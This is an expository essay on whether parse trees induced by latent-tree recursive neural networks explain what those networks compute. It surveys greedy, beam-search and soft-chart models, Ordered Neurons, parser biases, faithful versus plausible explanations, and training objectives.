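# Limits of reading induced parse trees as explanations of what a recursive neural network computes

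## Recursive networks, induced trees and what a tree is taken to explain

A recursive neural network turns a sentence into a single vector, which is a list of numbers. It starts with one vector per word and repeatedly merges two neighbouring vectors into one until a single vector represents the whole sentence. A classifier then uses that vector for some task, such as judging whether a film review is favourable. The order of the merges forms a tree. Early networks of this kind needed people to supply the tree, while later ones produce it themselves. Whether such a tree explains what the network computed from the sentence depends largely on what happens inside each merge, which the tree does not show. It is easy to read as an explanation because it resembles the diagrams linguists draw of sentence structure.

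### Constituents and binary trees

A constituent is a stretch of a sentence that forms a unit. Williams, Drozdov and Bowman (2017), in *Do latent tree learning models identify meaningful structure in sentences?*, show why units matter with the sentence "I saw the man with the telescope". If the man has the telescope, "with the telescope" belongs with "man". If the speaker is looking through it, the same three words belong with "saw the man". Brackets make the difference visible:

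- (I (saw (the (man (with (the telescope))))))
- (I ((saw (the man)) (with (the telescope))))

Each pair of brackets marks one constituent and one merge. The trees are binary, meaning every unit larger than a word has exactly two parts, so a sentence of n words takes n − 1 merges. A seven-word sentence takes six merges and has 132 possible binary trees.

Researchers compare two trees by counting the constituents they share. Precision, P, is the share of the first tree's constituents that also occur in the second; recall, R, is the share of the second tree's constituents that occur in the first. The F1 score is 2PR/(P + R), scaled to run from 0 to 100. It is "unlabelled" if it ignores grammatical names such as "noun phrase". Two binary trees over the same words have equally many constituents, so here P, R and F1 are equal. The telescope trees correspond to different readings of who has the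 telescope, but they share four of their six constituents: "the telescope", "with the telescope", everything from "saw" onwards, and the whole sentence. Their F1 is therefore fairly high, at 67, or 60 if one leaves out the whole sentence, which every tree contains.

### The recursive cell

The recursive cell is the function that does the merging. In *Beam Tree Recursive Cells*, Ray Chowdhury and Caragea (2023) describe it as a function R that takes two vectors and returns one, v = R(a, b). The network learns R during training and uses the same R at every merge. Since v normally has the same size as a and b, it can be an input to the next merge. In the tree, v is the parent and a and b are its children. The vectors that a network computes on the way to its answer, including v, are called its hidden states.

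Their example is the expression 2 + 4 × 4 + 3, with a vector for each of its seven symbols. A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads from left to right and updates a single state, beginning from an initial state h0:

R(R(R(R(R(R(R(h0, 2), +), 4), ×), 4), +), 3)

A recursive network can apply its cell along other trees, for instance this one:

R(R(R(R(2, +), R(R(4, ×), 4)), +), 3)

In the second version, the network merges 4 × 4 into one vector before combining it with "2 +", which follows the order of operations in arithmetic. The recurrent version has no vector for 4 × 4 alone, because each of its states covers everything from the first symbol to the current one.

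Doing the sum strictly from left to right gives 27 instead of 21, but an RNN can still get 21. As Ray Chowdhury and Caragea point out, it can learn to hold "2 +" in its state until it has dealt with 4 × 4, though in practice RNNs have difficulty organising their memory this way over long inputs. An RNN amounts to a recursive network whose tree branches to the left for every input, so even in this small example its tree is wrong for the expression while its answer may be right.

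### Networks that learn their own trees

A recursive network needs a tree before it can start merging. Annotators can draw the tree, or a separate program trained on annotators' trees can produce it, but many languages and tasks have no such trees, and a program trained on newspaper text may do badly on other kinds of text. A latent-tree model contains its own parser, which decides which neighbours to merge next, and it learns the parser and the cell together from the task, with no correct trees to copy. The tree it produces for a given input is the induced tree, and the reference tree for that input is the gold tree.

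Kemal and Lieck (2026), in *Hierarchical Token Merging with Recursive Autoencoders for Unsupervised Grammar Induction*, train a recursive autoencoder to compress a whole sequence into one small vector and rebuild the sequence from it. They hope that merging tokens along grammatical lines will be the most efficient way to compress the sequence. The model takes all possible trees into account during training and produces a single tree at test time.

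Researchers had good reasons to take induced trees seriously. When Williams and colleagues studied them, published latent-tree models had done better at sentence understanding than comparable networks using trees from conventional parsers. Williams and colleagues reasoned that if a consistent, principled grammar lay behind that success, linguists might want to study it. Induced trees also have an advantage over most explanations of neural networks, which are constructed after the fact, because the network's computation follows the tree.

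And some of the trees look right. For "john saw a man with binoculars", one of the models in *Beam Tree Recursive Cells* produced, among others, these two:

- ((john saw) ((a man) (with binoculars)))
- (((john saw) (a man)) (with binoculars))

Ray Chowdhury and Caragea match the first tree to the reading in which the man has the binoculars and the second to the one in which John looks through them. However, both trees group "john saw" as a unit, which is easy to overlook when attending only to the binoculars. Mainstream syntax groups a verb with its object, not its subject, as Williams and colleagues note when they find the same grouping in another model.

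### ListOps and natural language

Latent-tree models trained on English had learned odd grammars, and Nangia and Bowman (2018) wanted to know whether the models did not need a better grammar or could not learn one. Because it is hard to tell a bad tree from an unusual one in English, they built *ListOps*, an artificial task in which the structure is known.

A ListOps input is a nested list of single-digit numbers, with an operator at the start of each list: MAX, MIN, MED (the median) or SUM_MOD (the last digit of the sum). The answer is also a single digit. For example, [MAX 2 [MIN 4 7] 0] = 4, because the smaller of 4 and 7 is 4, and the largest of 2, 4 and 0 is 4.

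The network receives this as eight symbols, because each operator and its opening bracket form one symbol and each closing bracket is a separate symbol. The gold tree branches to the left within each list. The operator merges with the first item, the result merges with the next item, and so on up to the closing bracket. An inner list is complete before it joins the outer one as a single item. There are seven merges in total, and the table shows how little a straightforward calculation has to store after each merge.

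| Stretch of input merged | What the calculation must keep |
|---|---|
| [MAX 2 | taking a maximum; 2 so far |
| [MIN 4 | taking a minimum; 4 so far |
| [MIN 4 7 | taking a minimum; 4 so far |
| [MIN 4 7 ] | the number 4 |
| [MAX 2 [MIN 4 7 ] | taking a maximum; 4 so far |
| [MAX 2 [MIN 4 7 ] 0 | taking a maximum; 4 so far |
| [MAX 2 [MIN 4 7 ] 0 ] | the number 4 |

A network that follows the gold tree never has to store more than one list's worth of information in a single vector, however deep the nesting. An RNN reading the same input has to keep track of every list that is still open, so it must store more as the nesting gets deeper. Nangia and Bowman therefore expected the task to be easy for a network with the right trees and hard for one without them.

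The single correct parse of a ListOps expression depends on both its brackets and a design choice. The brackets determine which numbers belong to which operator: 7 belongs to MIN, and a tree that attaches it to MAX is wrong about the expression. Nangia and Bowman chose the left-branching order inside a list to save memory. If a list branched to the right, the operator would join last, and the model would have to carry the entire list until then, as *Ordered Memory* (2019) also explains in describing the task. A list of two numbers takes little memory to carry, so a network could merge 4 with 7 first, keep both, and apply MIN afterwards. It would lose F1 points against the gold tree despite interpreting the expression correctly. Nangia and Bowman say only that they know of no reasonably effective strategy that departs dramatically from their reference trees.

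The natural-language experiments mostly use natural language inference, in which the network receives two sentences and predicts whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. In Williams and colleagues' version, the network encodes each sentence along its own tree, and the classifier receives only the two final vectors and simple combinations of them.

Researchers take gold trees from the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text with trees drawn by hand, or from a program trained to draw trees in the same style. Williams and colleagues use the treebank's Wall Street Journal text for one comparison, after converting its trees to binary form without labels. For the inference sentences, they use trees from such a program, the Stanford Parser. These gold trees are less authoritative than those of ListOps because a sentence may have several valid parses while the corpus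 records only one. Kemal and Lieck observe that a model can therefore produce a correct parse that doesn't match the gold tree.

### Three claims and three reservations

Suppose a latent-tree model answers 21 for 2 + 4 × 4 + 3 and outputs a tree that groups 4 × 4. A reader can conclude at least that the network applied its cell to the pairs of vectors grouped in the tree, in the order the tree shows. This is true by construction if the model uses a single tree for each input.

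The tree does not establish the stronger claim that the vectors respect the grouping, so that the network treats 4 × 4 as a unit and keeps it apart from the 2. The vector for the merged piece could hold the three symbols without evaluating them, and a later merge could combine them with the rest in some other way.

The tree doesn't establish the boldest conclusion drawn from it, that the cell multiplied at the node for 4 × 4 and got 16. The tree would look the same if the cell had added four fours, recalled a combination that was common in training, or passed the unfinished product upwards.

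In an appendix, before showing any trees, Ray Chowdhury and Caragea give three reasons for drawing only limited conclusions from them. First, if a model is free to find whatever structure suits its task, it is unclear what to judge that structure against, apart from performance on the task. Second, the cell may override some of the parser's decisions, so that its result follows a different grouping from the tree along which the network applies it. Third, the cell is itself a black box, so even a tree that perfectly matched the network's real grouping would not explain how the cell uses it.

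The possibility of override undermines the claim about groupings, and the opacity of the cell undermines the claim about the calculation, but neither affects the claim about merges. Ray Chowdhury and Caragea do not report observing override in their own cell. They argue by analogy that since simple RNNs, whose explicit tree never changes, show some ability to model other trees in their hidden states, a cell inside a more flexible network could presumably do the same. This makes override possible for any given tree but does not establish that it happens.

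In a follow-up paper, *Efficient Beam Tree Recursion*, Ray Chowdhury and Caragea (2023) list this loose connection between tree and computation among the attractions of recursive networks. They describe the tree as "only a rough contour for information flow", which the network can learn to go around. The network can therefore still give an accurate answer when the tree is poor, but for the same reason the tree may not explain how the network reached that answer.

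They concede in the earlier paper's appendix that the trees may still give "some rough idea of the inner workings" of their models. That idea might include what each vector can depend on, though the tree does not determine what the vector contains. For example, the cell at the node for 4 × 4 receives nothing from the 2 or the 3, so its vector can depend only on the symbols 4, × and 4. This inference requires word vectors that start out independent of one another. It fails for the main models of Williams and colleagues, which first pass the words through an RNN that reads in both directions and so mixes information from the neighbours into every word before the first merge.

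### Faithful and plausible explanations

The terms "plausible" and "faithful", from the literature on explaining language-processing systems, distinguish a tree that looks right from one that describes what the network computed. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process. An explanation can have either quality without the other. They mention systems trained on human-written explanations to justify each decision. The justifications will sound human, but nothing ties them to how the model decided. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case for a judge weighing a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

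Three of their guidelines bear directly on induced trees. They warn against trusting a model because its design supposedly makes it "inherently interpretable", since this claim needs proof like any other. Their example is attention, a mechanism in which a network assigns visible weights to the words of its input. Researchers treated these weights as a built-in explanation until later work cast doubt on that reading. An induced tree has a similar appeal because it comes from inside the network, but this establishes little beyond which merges the network made.

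They also want to keep human judgement and human-made gold labels out of any test of faithfulness. People cannot tell by looking whether an explanation is faithful, since if they already understood the model they would not need one. Gold labels bring in ideas about what the model ought to do. By this criterion, an F1 score against the Penn Treebank measures plausibility. The lack of a standard for good trees, which worries Ray Chowdhury and Caragea, is then a smaller obstacle than it seems for anyone who wants to know what the network did, because even a perfect standard would not show that. A perfect score on ListOps would not show it alone either, but it is stronger evidence because the task is so hard to do without the right structure.

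One common way of testing faithfulness is poorly suited to induced trees. Jacovi and Goldberg find that many tests rely on the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. On that assumption, a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that always agree. But two latent-tree models could reach the same answers by different merges, and each tree would correctly record its own network's merges. Different trees from equally good models are evidence against the task having a single grammar to discover, but much weaker evidence that either tree is unfaithful to its network.

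Jacovi and Goldberg also propose asking how faithful an explanation is, and for which tasks and inputs, rather than whether it is faithful. An explanation is an approximation that loses information, so a determined critic will always find a counterexample. A latent-tree model's trees might explain what it computes on ListOps well, but explain what it computes on natural language inference poorly.

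Later work has kept the distinction and made clear how hard faithfulness is to measure. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) adds a separate quality, utility, which is whether an explanation helps people do what they set out to do. She writes that researchers have to rely on proxies for faithfulness because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. These proxies rest on different assumptions and can lead to different verdicts, and Sun calls validating faithfulness an open problem.

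*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) applies the distinction between plausible and faithful explanations to a technique that puts a language model's internal states into words. A description of the model as deciding to soften bad news is highly plausible but could still be unfaithful. The paper asks for a check that could refute the explanation, such as predicting how the model will behave when someone intervenes on it. Seeing that a printed tree puts the binoculars in a sensible place is not such a check, because the tree would look just as good if the cell had ignored it.

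## How the parser picks a tree and how the tree is read out

A printed tree lists the network's actual merges only if the network used a single tree for that input, and many latent-tree models do not. Some average the results of several trees, others blend all possible trees as they compute, and one much-studied network produces trees without merging anything. A reader can learn different things from the tree in each case.

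### Greedy merging

Choi, Yoo and Lee (2017), in *Learning to Compose Task-Specific Tree Structures*, introduced Gumbel Tree-LSTM, whose parser merges one pair at a time and never goes back on a choice. They adapted its cell from the long short-term memory network (LSTM), a kind of RNN with gates that control what it keeps and discards. Given a row of vectors h1, h2, …, hn, the network goes through these steps:

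1. It applies the cell to every pair of neighbours, which gives n − 1 candidate parents, pi = R(hi, hi+1).
2. It scores each candidate with a linear function. It multiplies each number in pi by a learned weight and adds up the results.
3. It picks the candidate with the highest score.
4. It puts that candidate in the place of its two children, leaves all other vectors as they were, and starts again with a row that is one vector shorter.

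Choi and colleagues illustrate this with "the cat sat on", where the candidates are "the cat", "cat sat" and "sat on". If "the cat" scores highest, the next round starts from three vectors, for "the cat", "sat" and "on". During training the network picks a candidate at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be chosen, but at test time it always picks the highest-scoring one.

A seven-word sentence takes six rounds, in which the network computes 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 21 candidates, counting those it computes again in a later round. The tree shows only the six that the parser keeps, although the parser chose them by comparing them with the other 15. The parser also has to merge a pair in every round, so even a string of unrelated words gets a complete tree. A constituent in the tree is a pair that the parser chose over the others available in that round, which doesn't mean it is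 a good unit.

In the better-performing version of the model, an LSTM first reads the sentence from left to right. With vectors of 300 numbers, this step raised accuracy on natural language inference from 84.4 to 85.6 per cent. A node can then depend on words outside its phrase, as in the main models of Williams and colleagues. For example, the node for "an elephant" may already depend on "i shot".

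### A score taken from the cell's output

The parser in this design scores each pair of children using only their candidate parent, which the cell computes. The cell's output therefore has to carry the information later merges need and also score high when the pair is worth merging early. Such a pair need not be a grammatical unit. If combining a verb with the article after it helps the task, the cell can learn to give that pair a high-scoring output.

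In *Efficient Beam Tree Recursion*, Ray Chowdhury and Caragea call this an entanglement of the scorer with the cell. They wanted to remove it because running a large cell on every pair just to choose which one to merge wastes memory. In their version, a small two-layer network scores each pair of children, and the cell runs only on the pair chosen to merge. A greedy parser then applies the cell six times instead of 21 for a seven-word sentence.

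The new scorer reads only the first 64 numbers of each child's vector. Ray Chowdhury and Caragea reason that parsing needs only coarse information, since one can group an arithmetic expression correctly knowing that a symbol is a number but not which number. The two changes together cut peak memory use by a factor of 10 to 16 in their stress tests.

The separation is incomplete, as they acknowledge, because changing the cell can still change the tree. In the first round the children are word vectors, which the cell did not produce. From the second round on, some children are outputs of the cell, so the values it computes for those 64 numbers affect the next choice.

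### Trees that record the merges

At test time, Gumbel Tree-LSTM outputs the merges it carried out. So does RL-SPINN, a network by Yogatama and colleagues that keeps vectors on a stack, a pile it can access only from the top. At each step, RL-SPINN either puts the next word on the stack or merges the top two items, and the sequence of these operations determines the tree. It learns which operation to choose by reinforcement learning, that is, from rewards for good results. For both networks, the weakest of the claims about induced trees, that they show which pairs the network applied its cell to, holds without qualification.

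Choi and colleagues use such trees to compare tasks. Given the same sentence, their inference model first groups "i love this", while their sentiment model first groups "this very much". They suggest that each task needs its own structure. Because these models make hard choices, the two networks actually merged different pairs. But a couple of example sentences are too few to establish that the task caused the difference, since two networks trained on the same task might also have differed.

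A complete record of merges can still leave out part of how the network reaches its answer. *Unsupervised Learning of Explainable Parse Trees for Improved Generalisation* (2021) uses a Gumbel Tree-LSTM whose classifier applies attention to the cell's outputs. The network's answer therefore depends on the weight given to each output, which the parse tree does not show.

### Beam search over trees

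A greedy parser cannot undo its early mistakes. To reduce this problem, Ray Chowdhury and Caragea built their Beam Tree Cell around beam search, which keeps up to k partly built trees, called beams, at once. In most of their experiments, k is 5.

In every round, the network computes and scores all candidate parents within each beam. It converts the scores into probabilities and takes the k best candidates, so that k beams branch into k × k. Each new beam adds the logarithm of its latest candidate's probability to its running total. The network then keeps the k beams with the highest totals and drops the rest. At the end it has k vectors for the whole sentence, o1 to ok, with totals s1 to sk, and the classifier receives their weighted average:

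o = w1·o1 + … + wk·ok, where wi = exp(si) / (exp(s1) + … + exp(sk))

On ListOps expressions of 900 to 1,000 symbols, beam search raised accuracy from the greedy network's 37.9 per cent to 86.7 per cent. Both networks were trained on expressions of up to 100 symbols.

A variant called OneSoft top-k raised this to 97.2 per cent. With an ordinary cut-off, the discarded beams have no influence on what the network learns. OneSoft keeps the best k − 1 beams intact and fills the last place with a weighted average of all the others. This helps most when there are few beams: with k = 2, accuracy on the same long expressions rose from 50.2 to 91 per cent. The averaged beam has no single tree, because one position in it may mix a vector for "elephant" with a vector for "an elephant". At test time the network goes back to the ordinary cut-off, partly because this makes trees easy to extract. The trees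 therefore come from a slightly different procedure from the one used to train the cell. Kemal and Lieck's autoencoder has a larger difference of this kind, since it uses all trees in training and only one at test time.

Ray Chowdhury and Caragea print all the trees that their models produced for a few well-known sentences. One is "i shot an elephant in my pajamas", in which either the shooter or the elephant may be wearing the pajamas. The model with five beams and the ordinary cut-off, trained on natural language inference, gave four trees:

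| Weight | Tree | Two-word units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | ((i (shot an)) ((elephant in) (my pajamas))) | "shot an", "elephant in" and "my pajamas" |
| 0.21 | (((i shot) (an elephant)) ((in my) pajamas)) | "i shot", "an elephant" and "in my" |
| 0.19 | (((i shot) (an elephant)) (in (my pajamas))) | "i shot", "an elephant" and "my pajamas" |
| 0.19 | ((i shot) ((an elephant) ((in my) pajamas))) | "i shot", "an elephant" and "in my" |

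The classifier receives the average of four vectors, weighted by these weights, so no single tree produced the answer. The classifier is also nonlinear, so the average could in principle lead to a label that none of the four vectors would give alone.

Ray Chowdhury and Caragea match the second tree to the reading in which the shooter wears the pajamas and the fourth to the one in which the elephant does, and they find that the structures roughly agree with human intuition. The tree with the largest weight fits neither reading. It groups "shot an" and "elephant in", which standard English grammars don't treat as units. A conventional tree would be (i ((shot (an elephant)) (in (my pajamas)))) for the first reading and (i (shot ((an elephant) (in (my pajamas))))) for the second. The tree with the largest weight shares only "my pajamas" and the whole sentence with each of these, so its F1 is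 33 against both.

A weight of 0.40 does not mean that the model clearly preferred this tree. The five beams produced only four different trees, because different orders of merging can give the same tree. For example, the network may merge "shot an" before or after "my pajamas". Ray Chowdhury and Caragea add up the weights of such duplicates. For the four sentences they print from this model, every weight is close to a multiple of 0.2, so the five beams seem to have counted almost equally, and the top tree probably leads because two of them produced it. They note that the scores are spread out and consider training the model to concentrate them more. Duplicates also favour some tree shapes. A tree that branches only to the left has one possible order of merging, whereas the top tree here has 20 and so has more chances to fill several beams.

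Three trees contain the constituent "an elephant", with a combined weight of 0.59, compared with 0.40 for "shot an". The top tree separates "an" from "elephant", so a reader who sees only that tree would miss that most of the weight is on trees that keep them together. Judged by shared constituents, the third tree represents the set best, despite its weight of 0.19. Each tree has five constituents, not counting the whole sentence, and the third tree shares a weighted average of 2.8 of them across the set, compared with 2.2 for the top tree.

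The set also changes with the number of beams. With two beams, the model splits its weight evenly between the same top tree and ((i ((shot an) elephant)) ((in my) pajamas)), and neither tree has "an elephant" as a constituent. The two-beam model's accuracy on one of the standard inference test sets was 72.6 per cent, against 71.6 with five beams. The number of beams also applies during training, so the two models were trained separately and the comparison does not isolate the effect of the search at test time.

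Training on sentiment gives trees of another kind. The heaviest, at 0.24, branches almost entirely to the right:

(i (shot (an (elephant ((in my) pajamas)))))

The next, at 0.22, branches entirely to the left:

((((((i shot) an) elephant) in) my) pajamas)

The two trees share no constituent except the whole sentence, yet the model averages their vectors. Ray Chowdhury and Caragea call the sentiment trees more ill-formed. They suggest that judging sentiment may not give the parser a strong enough signal, or may not require exact structure. Under either explanation, the tree with the largest weight is not in any sense the model's parse of the sentence.

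### Soft trees

Beam models keep their trees separate until the last step, while soft models mix alternatives at every node. This mixing makes training easier because the network never selects just one alternative.

One way to do this is with a chart, a table that has an entry for every stretch of the sentence. *Jointly Learning Sentence Embeddings and Syntax with Unsupervised Tree-LSTMs* (2017) uses the example "neuro linguistic programming rocks". These four words can be split in two at three places, and the network computes a candidate vector for each split. It scores the candidates, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and stores the weighted sum as the vector for the whole phrase. It has already done the same for every shorter stretch, so the candidates are themselves built from weighted sums. For a seven-word sentence, the network applies its cell 56 times and all 132 possible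 trees contribute to the result, but any tree printed from the chart contains six merges.

A chart's final vector is not an average of the vectors that the individual trees would have given. The cell is nonlinear, so applying it to a blend of two vectors generally gives a different result from applying it to each vector and blending the results. A chart model mixes the trees' contributions from the bottom up, so one cannot ask what each tree contributed, as one can with a beam model.

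Ray Chowdhury and Caragea (2021), in *Modeling Hierarchical Structures with Continuous Recursive Neural Networks*, soften the merges themselves. Their network gives every position a probability of merging with its right-hand neighbour, c, and a probability of still existing, e. A merge replaces the vector r at the neighbour's position with

c × R(left, r) + (1 − c) × r

where "left" is the vector to its left, and the existence of the left position shrinks from e to e × (1 − c). If c is always 0 or 1, this is an ordinary recursive network. In between, the network partly makes the merge and partly does not.

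Suppose that c is 0.7 for "my" in "in my pajamas", and that the network leaves "in" unmerged at this step. The last position then holds 70 per cent of the merged vector for "my pajamas" and 30 per cent of plain "pajamas", while "my" remains with a weight of 0.3. At the next step, the left-hand neighbour of the last position is 30 per cent "my" and 70 per cent "in", and the network merges that mixture. Printing a tree requires turning the 0.7 into a yes or a no, so the tree would look the same if the value had been 0.99.

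Choi and colleagues raised a similar concern in 2017, writing that the structures of soft models are ambiguous and hard to interpret. They saw charts as an improvement, since every entry is at least an explicit sum over the ways to split one specific stretch of the sentence.

The network in *Ordered Memory* also has a stack, but a soft one. As it reads each word, it spreads attention over its memory slots, and the attention determines how much of the existing material it combines before adding the word. *Ordered Memory* describes the read-out as an approximate inference of what the network computed. For each word, the read-out takes the slot with the most attention, treats that slot as if it had received all the attention, and works out how many complete merges this would imply. The network itself uses the soft attention in both training and testing.

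On ListOps these rounded trees reach an F1 of 100, and 99.97 per cent of answers are correct. This is good evidence that the network puts most of its attention on the right slot at every step. It does not show how much goes to other slots, because rounding gives the same tree whether a slot gets just over half of the attention or nearly all of it.

*Augmenting Transformers with Recursively Composed Multi-Grained Representations* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes a model, ReCAT, that uses the read-out tree inside the network. ReCAT fills soft charts, then builds a tree by splitting the whole sentence at the highest-scoring point and repeating this inside each part. It passes to a Transformer, the attention-based architecture of most current language models, only the vectors of the words and constituents in that tree, 13 of them for a seven-word sentence. The tree therefore summarizes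 the chart and also shows exactly which vectors the later layers receive.

A reader still has to interpret those vectors carefully, because ReCAT goes up through its charts and then back down, and the downward pass adds information from outside each constituent. The vector for "my pajamas" can therefore contain information about the elephant. Before both passes, a separate parser removes many possible splits to save time, so the printed tree is the best of those that were left.

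### Trees from the gates of a recurrent network

Shen, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *Ordered Neurons*, obtain trees from a modified LSTM that reads text from left to right, learns to predict the next word, and has no merges to record. The numbers it stores have a fixed order, and an additional gate, the master forget gate, ensures that when the network erases a number, it also erases those ranked below it. Long-lasting information should therefore end up in the high ranks and short-lived information in the low ones.

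The idea behind the read-out is that the end of a constituent is a good moment to forget its details. When a small phrase ends, the network should clear only the lowest ranks, and when a large one ends, it should clear many. The gate's values f1 to fD run from near 0, for erased, up to 1, for kept. At each word, the amount erased is

d = D − (f1 + f2 + … + fD)

The parser, which does not affect the network's predictions, finds the word with the largest d and splits the sentence just before it. It then pairs that word with everything to its right and splits the remaining stretches the same way.

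Each of the network's three layers has its own gates and produces its own trees. Their average F1 against the Wall Street Journal trees of the Penn Treebank was 20.0 for the first layer, 47.7 for the second and 36.6 for the third. Random trees scored 18.4, and trees that always branch to the right scored 39.8. Shen and colleagues suggest that the outer layers may be too occupied with local information because they are closest to the words. Even if so, the network predicts words with all three layers, so picking the second layer's trees because they agree best with the annotators selects for plausibility.

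The same comparison includes the hard-choice models, with scores that Williams and colleagues had measured on a larger portion of the same text. Gumbel Tree-LSTM scored 19.0 and RL-SPINN 13.2. These networks do merge along their trees, but they score about as well as chance or worse. The trees most like a linguist's come from Ordered Neurons, which never merges along them. Its tree describes only the relative amounts that one layer forgot at each word, after the parser has turned those amounts into brackets.

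### What the read-out adds

The parser that does this for Ordered Neurons has preferences of its own, as Dyer, Melis and Blunsom (2019), in *A Critical Analysis of Biased Parsers in Unsupervised Parsing*, proved. Their example is "some trees grow branches leftwards", with the intended tree

((some trees) ((grow branches) leftwards))

To separate the subject from the rest, "grow" must have the highest score in the sentence. But then it also has the highest score within "grow branches leftwards", so the parser splits it off next, giving (grow (branches leftwards)). No set of scores produces the intended tree. In general, the parser can't produce any tree whose brackets, ignoring those around single words, contain a closing bracket followed directly by two opening ones.

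For five words, this excludes one of the 14 possible trees, and for seven words it excludes 35 of 132. The share of trees the parser can print falls towards zero as sentences get longer. Of the four trees for the elephant sentence in the table above, it could print only the third.

The restriction comes with a bias toward right-branching trees. If all orderings of the scores are equally likely, a group of words at the end of the sentence is twice as likely to become a constituent as one of the same length at the beginning. English trees mostly branch to the right, so this bias improves the F1 score without any contribution from the network.

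The size of the benefit depends on the comparison. In a simulation without a network, Dyer and colleagues estimated an F1 of 19.9 for trees with the parser's preference and 18.3 for trees drawn evenly, on sentences of all lengths. Using scores from a real network, they also compared the parser with its mirror image, which attaches the highest-scoring word to the left-hand part. The parser's F1 was 47.0 and the mirrored parser's was 33.8. This second gap probably overstates the preference's effect, because the mirrored parser also places each boundary after the word at which the network forgets, instead of before it. The first gap may understate the effect, because the simulation's random scores give the parser little useful information.

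The network in that comparison was an ordinary LSTM. Dyer and colleagues added up the values of its standard forget gates and gave the totals to the same parser. The LSTM scored 47.0, close to the 47.7 of Ordered Neurons, but it was further behind on sentences of up to ten words (60.1 against 65.1). A good tree from the gates of Ordered Neurons is therefore weak evidence that its special design makes it work more like a tree-building network. Dyer and colleagues conclude that the parser can make language models look more syntactic than they are.

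They also describe two remedies: a parser can produce every binary tree if it scores either the gaps between words or whole stretches of the sentence. But an ordinary language model has no obvious quantity to use as such a score. Networks that learn a parser don't have this problem. ReCAT, for instance, scores gaps when it prunes its chart and compares ways of splitting whole stretches when it reads out the final tree.

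*Latent Tree Learning with Ordered Neurons* (Zhang, 2020) compares the second layer's trees with the treebank over five training runs of the network. The trees contained 57 per cent of noun phrases, against 23 per cent for random trees, and 56 per cent of verb phrases, against 13 per cent. They did much worse inside complicated noun phrases. They contained 27 per cent of the joined parts in phrases such as "the white shirt and blue jeans", against 17 per cent for random trees. They contained only 6 per cent of the units that limit the scope of a modifier, such as "Secretary of State" before a name, while random trees contained 22 per cent.

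Subordinate clauses showed the clearest pattern. In "before prices stabilize", the treebank's highest boundary is in front of "before", which keeps the clause whole, while the network's is in front of "stabilize", which cuts the clause in two. In a sample of 30 such clauses, the network's highest boundary was right before the verb in 67 to 90 per cent of cases, depending on the training run, whereas the treebank's never was.

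Zhang's explanation is that the network learns to predict the next word from the words before it. At "before" or "after", those words don't establish whether a clause is starting, since "after" may also begin "after 2 hours". A verb is a much more reliable sign that a large constituent has begun. In the example with the clothes, "white shirt" helps to predict "blue jeans", so it is useful to retain it across the boundary between them. Zhang offers both accounts as hypotheses and proposes training the network on a task that uses the words on both sides.

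If these accounts are right, a reader can learn more about the network from some of the mistakes in the trees than from the correct parts. The boundary before the verb comes from the network's scores. Much of what looks right after that boundary comes from the parser, which always splits the verb from whatever follows it and so reproduces the usual shape of an English verb phrase.

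## Why equally accurate models learn different trees

Even an exact record of a network's merges doesn't explain why the network made them. A latent-tree model learns which pairs to merge from a training task that rewards correct answers, so any reason for the merges has to come from that reward. Networks that do equally well at a task can therefore learn very different trees, some of which have little to do with grammar.

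### The training objective

Havrylov, Kruszewski and Joulin (2019), in *Cooperative Learning of Disjoint Syntax and Semantics*, treat the parser and the cell as two learners with a common goal. The parser gives each possible tree t for an input x a probability p(t | x). The network applies its cell along t and makes a prediction f(x, t), and a loss ℓ measures how far the prediction is from the correct answer y. For each training example, the quantity to minimise is the expected loss, which is a sum over all trees:

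Σ p(t | x) × ℓ(f(x, t), y)

The formula for the expected loss contains no gold tree. Suppose a sentence has one sensible tree and one nonsensical one, and the network gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 with either. The loss is usually the negative logarithm of that probability, here 0.11, so the expected loss is 0.11 however the parser divides its probability between the two trees. If the nonsensical tree raised the probability of the correct answer to 0.95, the loss with that tree would be 0.05, and training would favour the nonsensical tree.

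The expected loss replaces the loss of the network's average prediction over all trees, which is harder to compute. *Learning Latent Trees with Stochastic Perturbations and Differentiable Dynamic Programming* (Corro and Titov, 2019) makes the same substitution with trees that link words to each other instead of grouping them. The substitution works because an average of logarithms is never greater than the logarithm of the average, so the expected loss can't be lower than the loss it replaces. For two equally likely trees that give the correct answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the average prediction has a loss of 0.36 and the expected loss is 0.40. Both losses are lowest when the parser puts all its probability on the first tree, whatever that tree looks like.

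The objective includes grammar only if a term is added for it. In *Learning to Compose Words into Sentences with Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Yogatama and colleagues added one to a version of RL-SPINN, the network that learns its stack operations by reinforcement learning. Early in training, this version gets a reward for choosing the same operations as an external parser. The unsupervised version gets a reward only for its performance on the task. Its trees only have to be well formed, so it can't merge when the stack holds fewer than two items, or add a word when none is left.

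### Coadaptation

Both the cell and the parser learn from the expected loss, but this training signal is much more informative for the cell. Once the tree is fixed, the calculation from word vectors to loss is smooth, so backpropagation can apply the chain rule backwards through the merges to compute an exact gradient, which gives the direction in which to change each number in the cell.

The parser makes all-or-nothing choices. A small change in its scores usually leaves the tree as it was and occasionally switches it to another, so there is no slope to follow. RL-SPINN gets round this with a method called REINFORCE. It samples a tree t, measures the loss, and estimates the parser's gradient as

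ℓ(f(x, t), y) × ∂ log p(t | x) / ∂φ

where φ stands for the parser's learned numbers. Averaged over all trees, this is the correct gradient of the expected loss, but an estimate from a few samples is very noisy. A 20-word sentence has about 1.8 billion binary trees, of which the network tries a handful. Each tree also gets a single score, so a good merge takes the blame for bad merges elsewhere in the same tree.

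The formula also implies that the average gradient is exactly zero when every tree gives the same loss, because the probabilities always add up to 1 and raising some means lowering others. So if the cell works equally well with any tree, the parser's updates are only noise.

A different problem arises when the cell works well only with trees it has already seen, which Drozdov and Bowman identified in 2017 as coadaptation. Havrylov and colleagues attribute it to the parser's initial bias toward certain trees and to the difference in how fast the parser and the cell learn. The cell usually learns faster, and it learns from the trees the parser produces at the start. After that, the parser explores only strategies close to its first ones.

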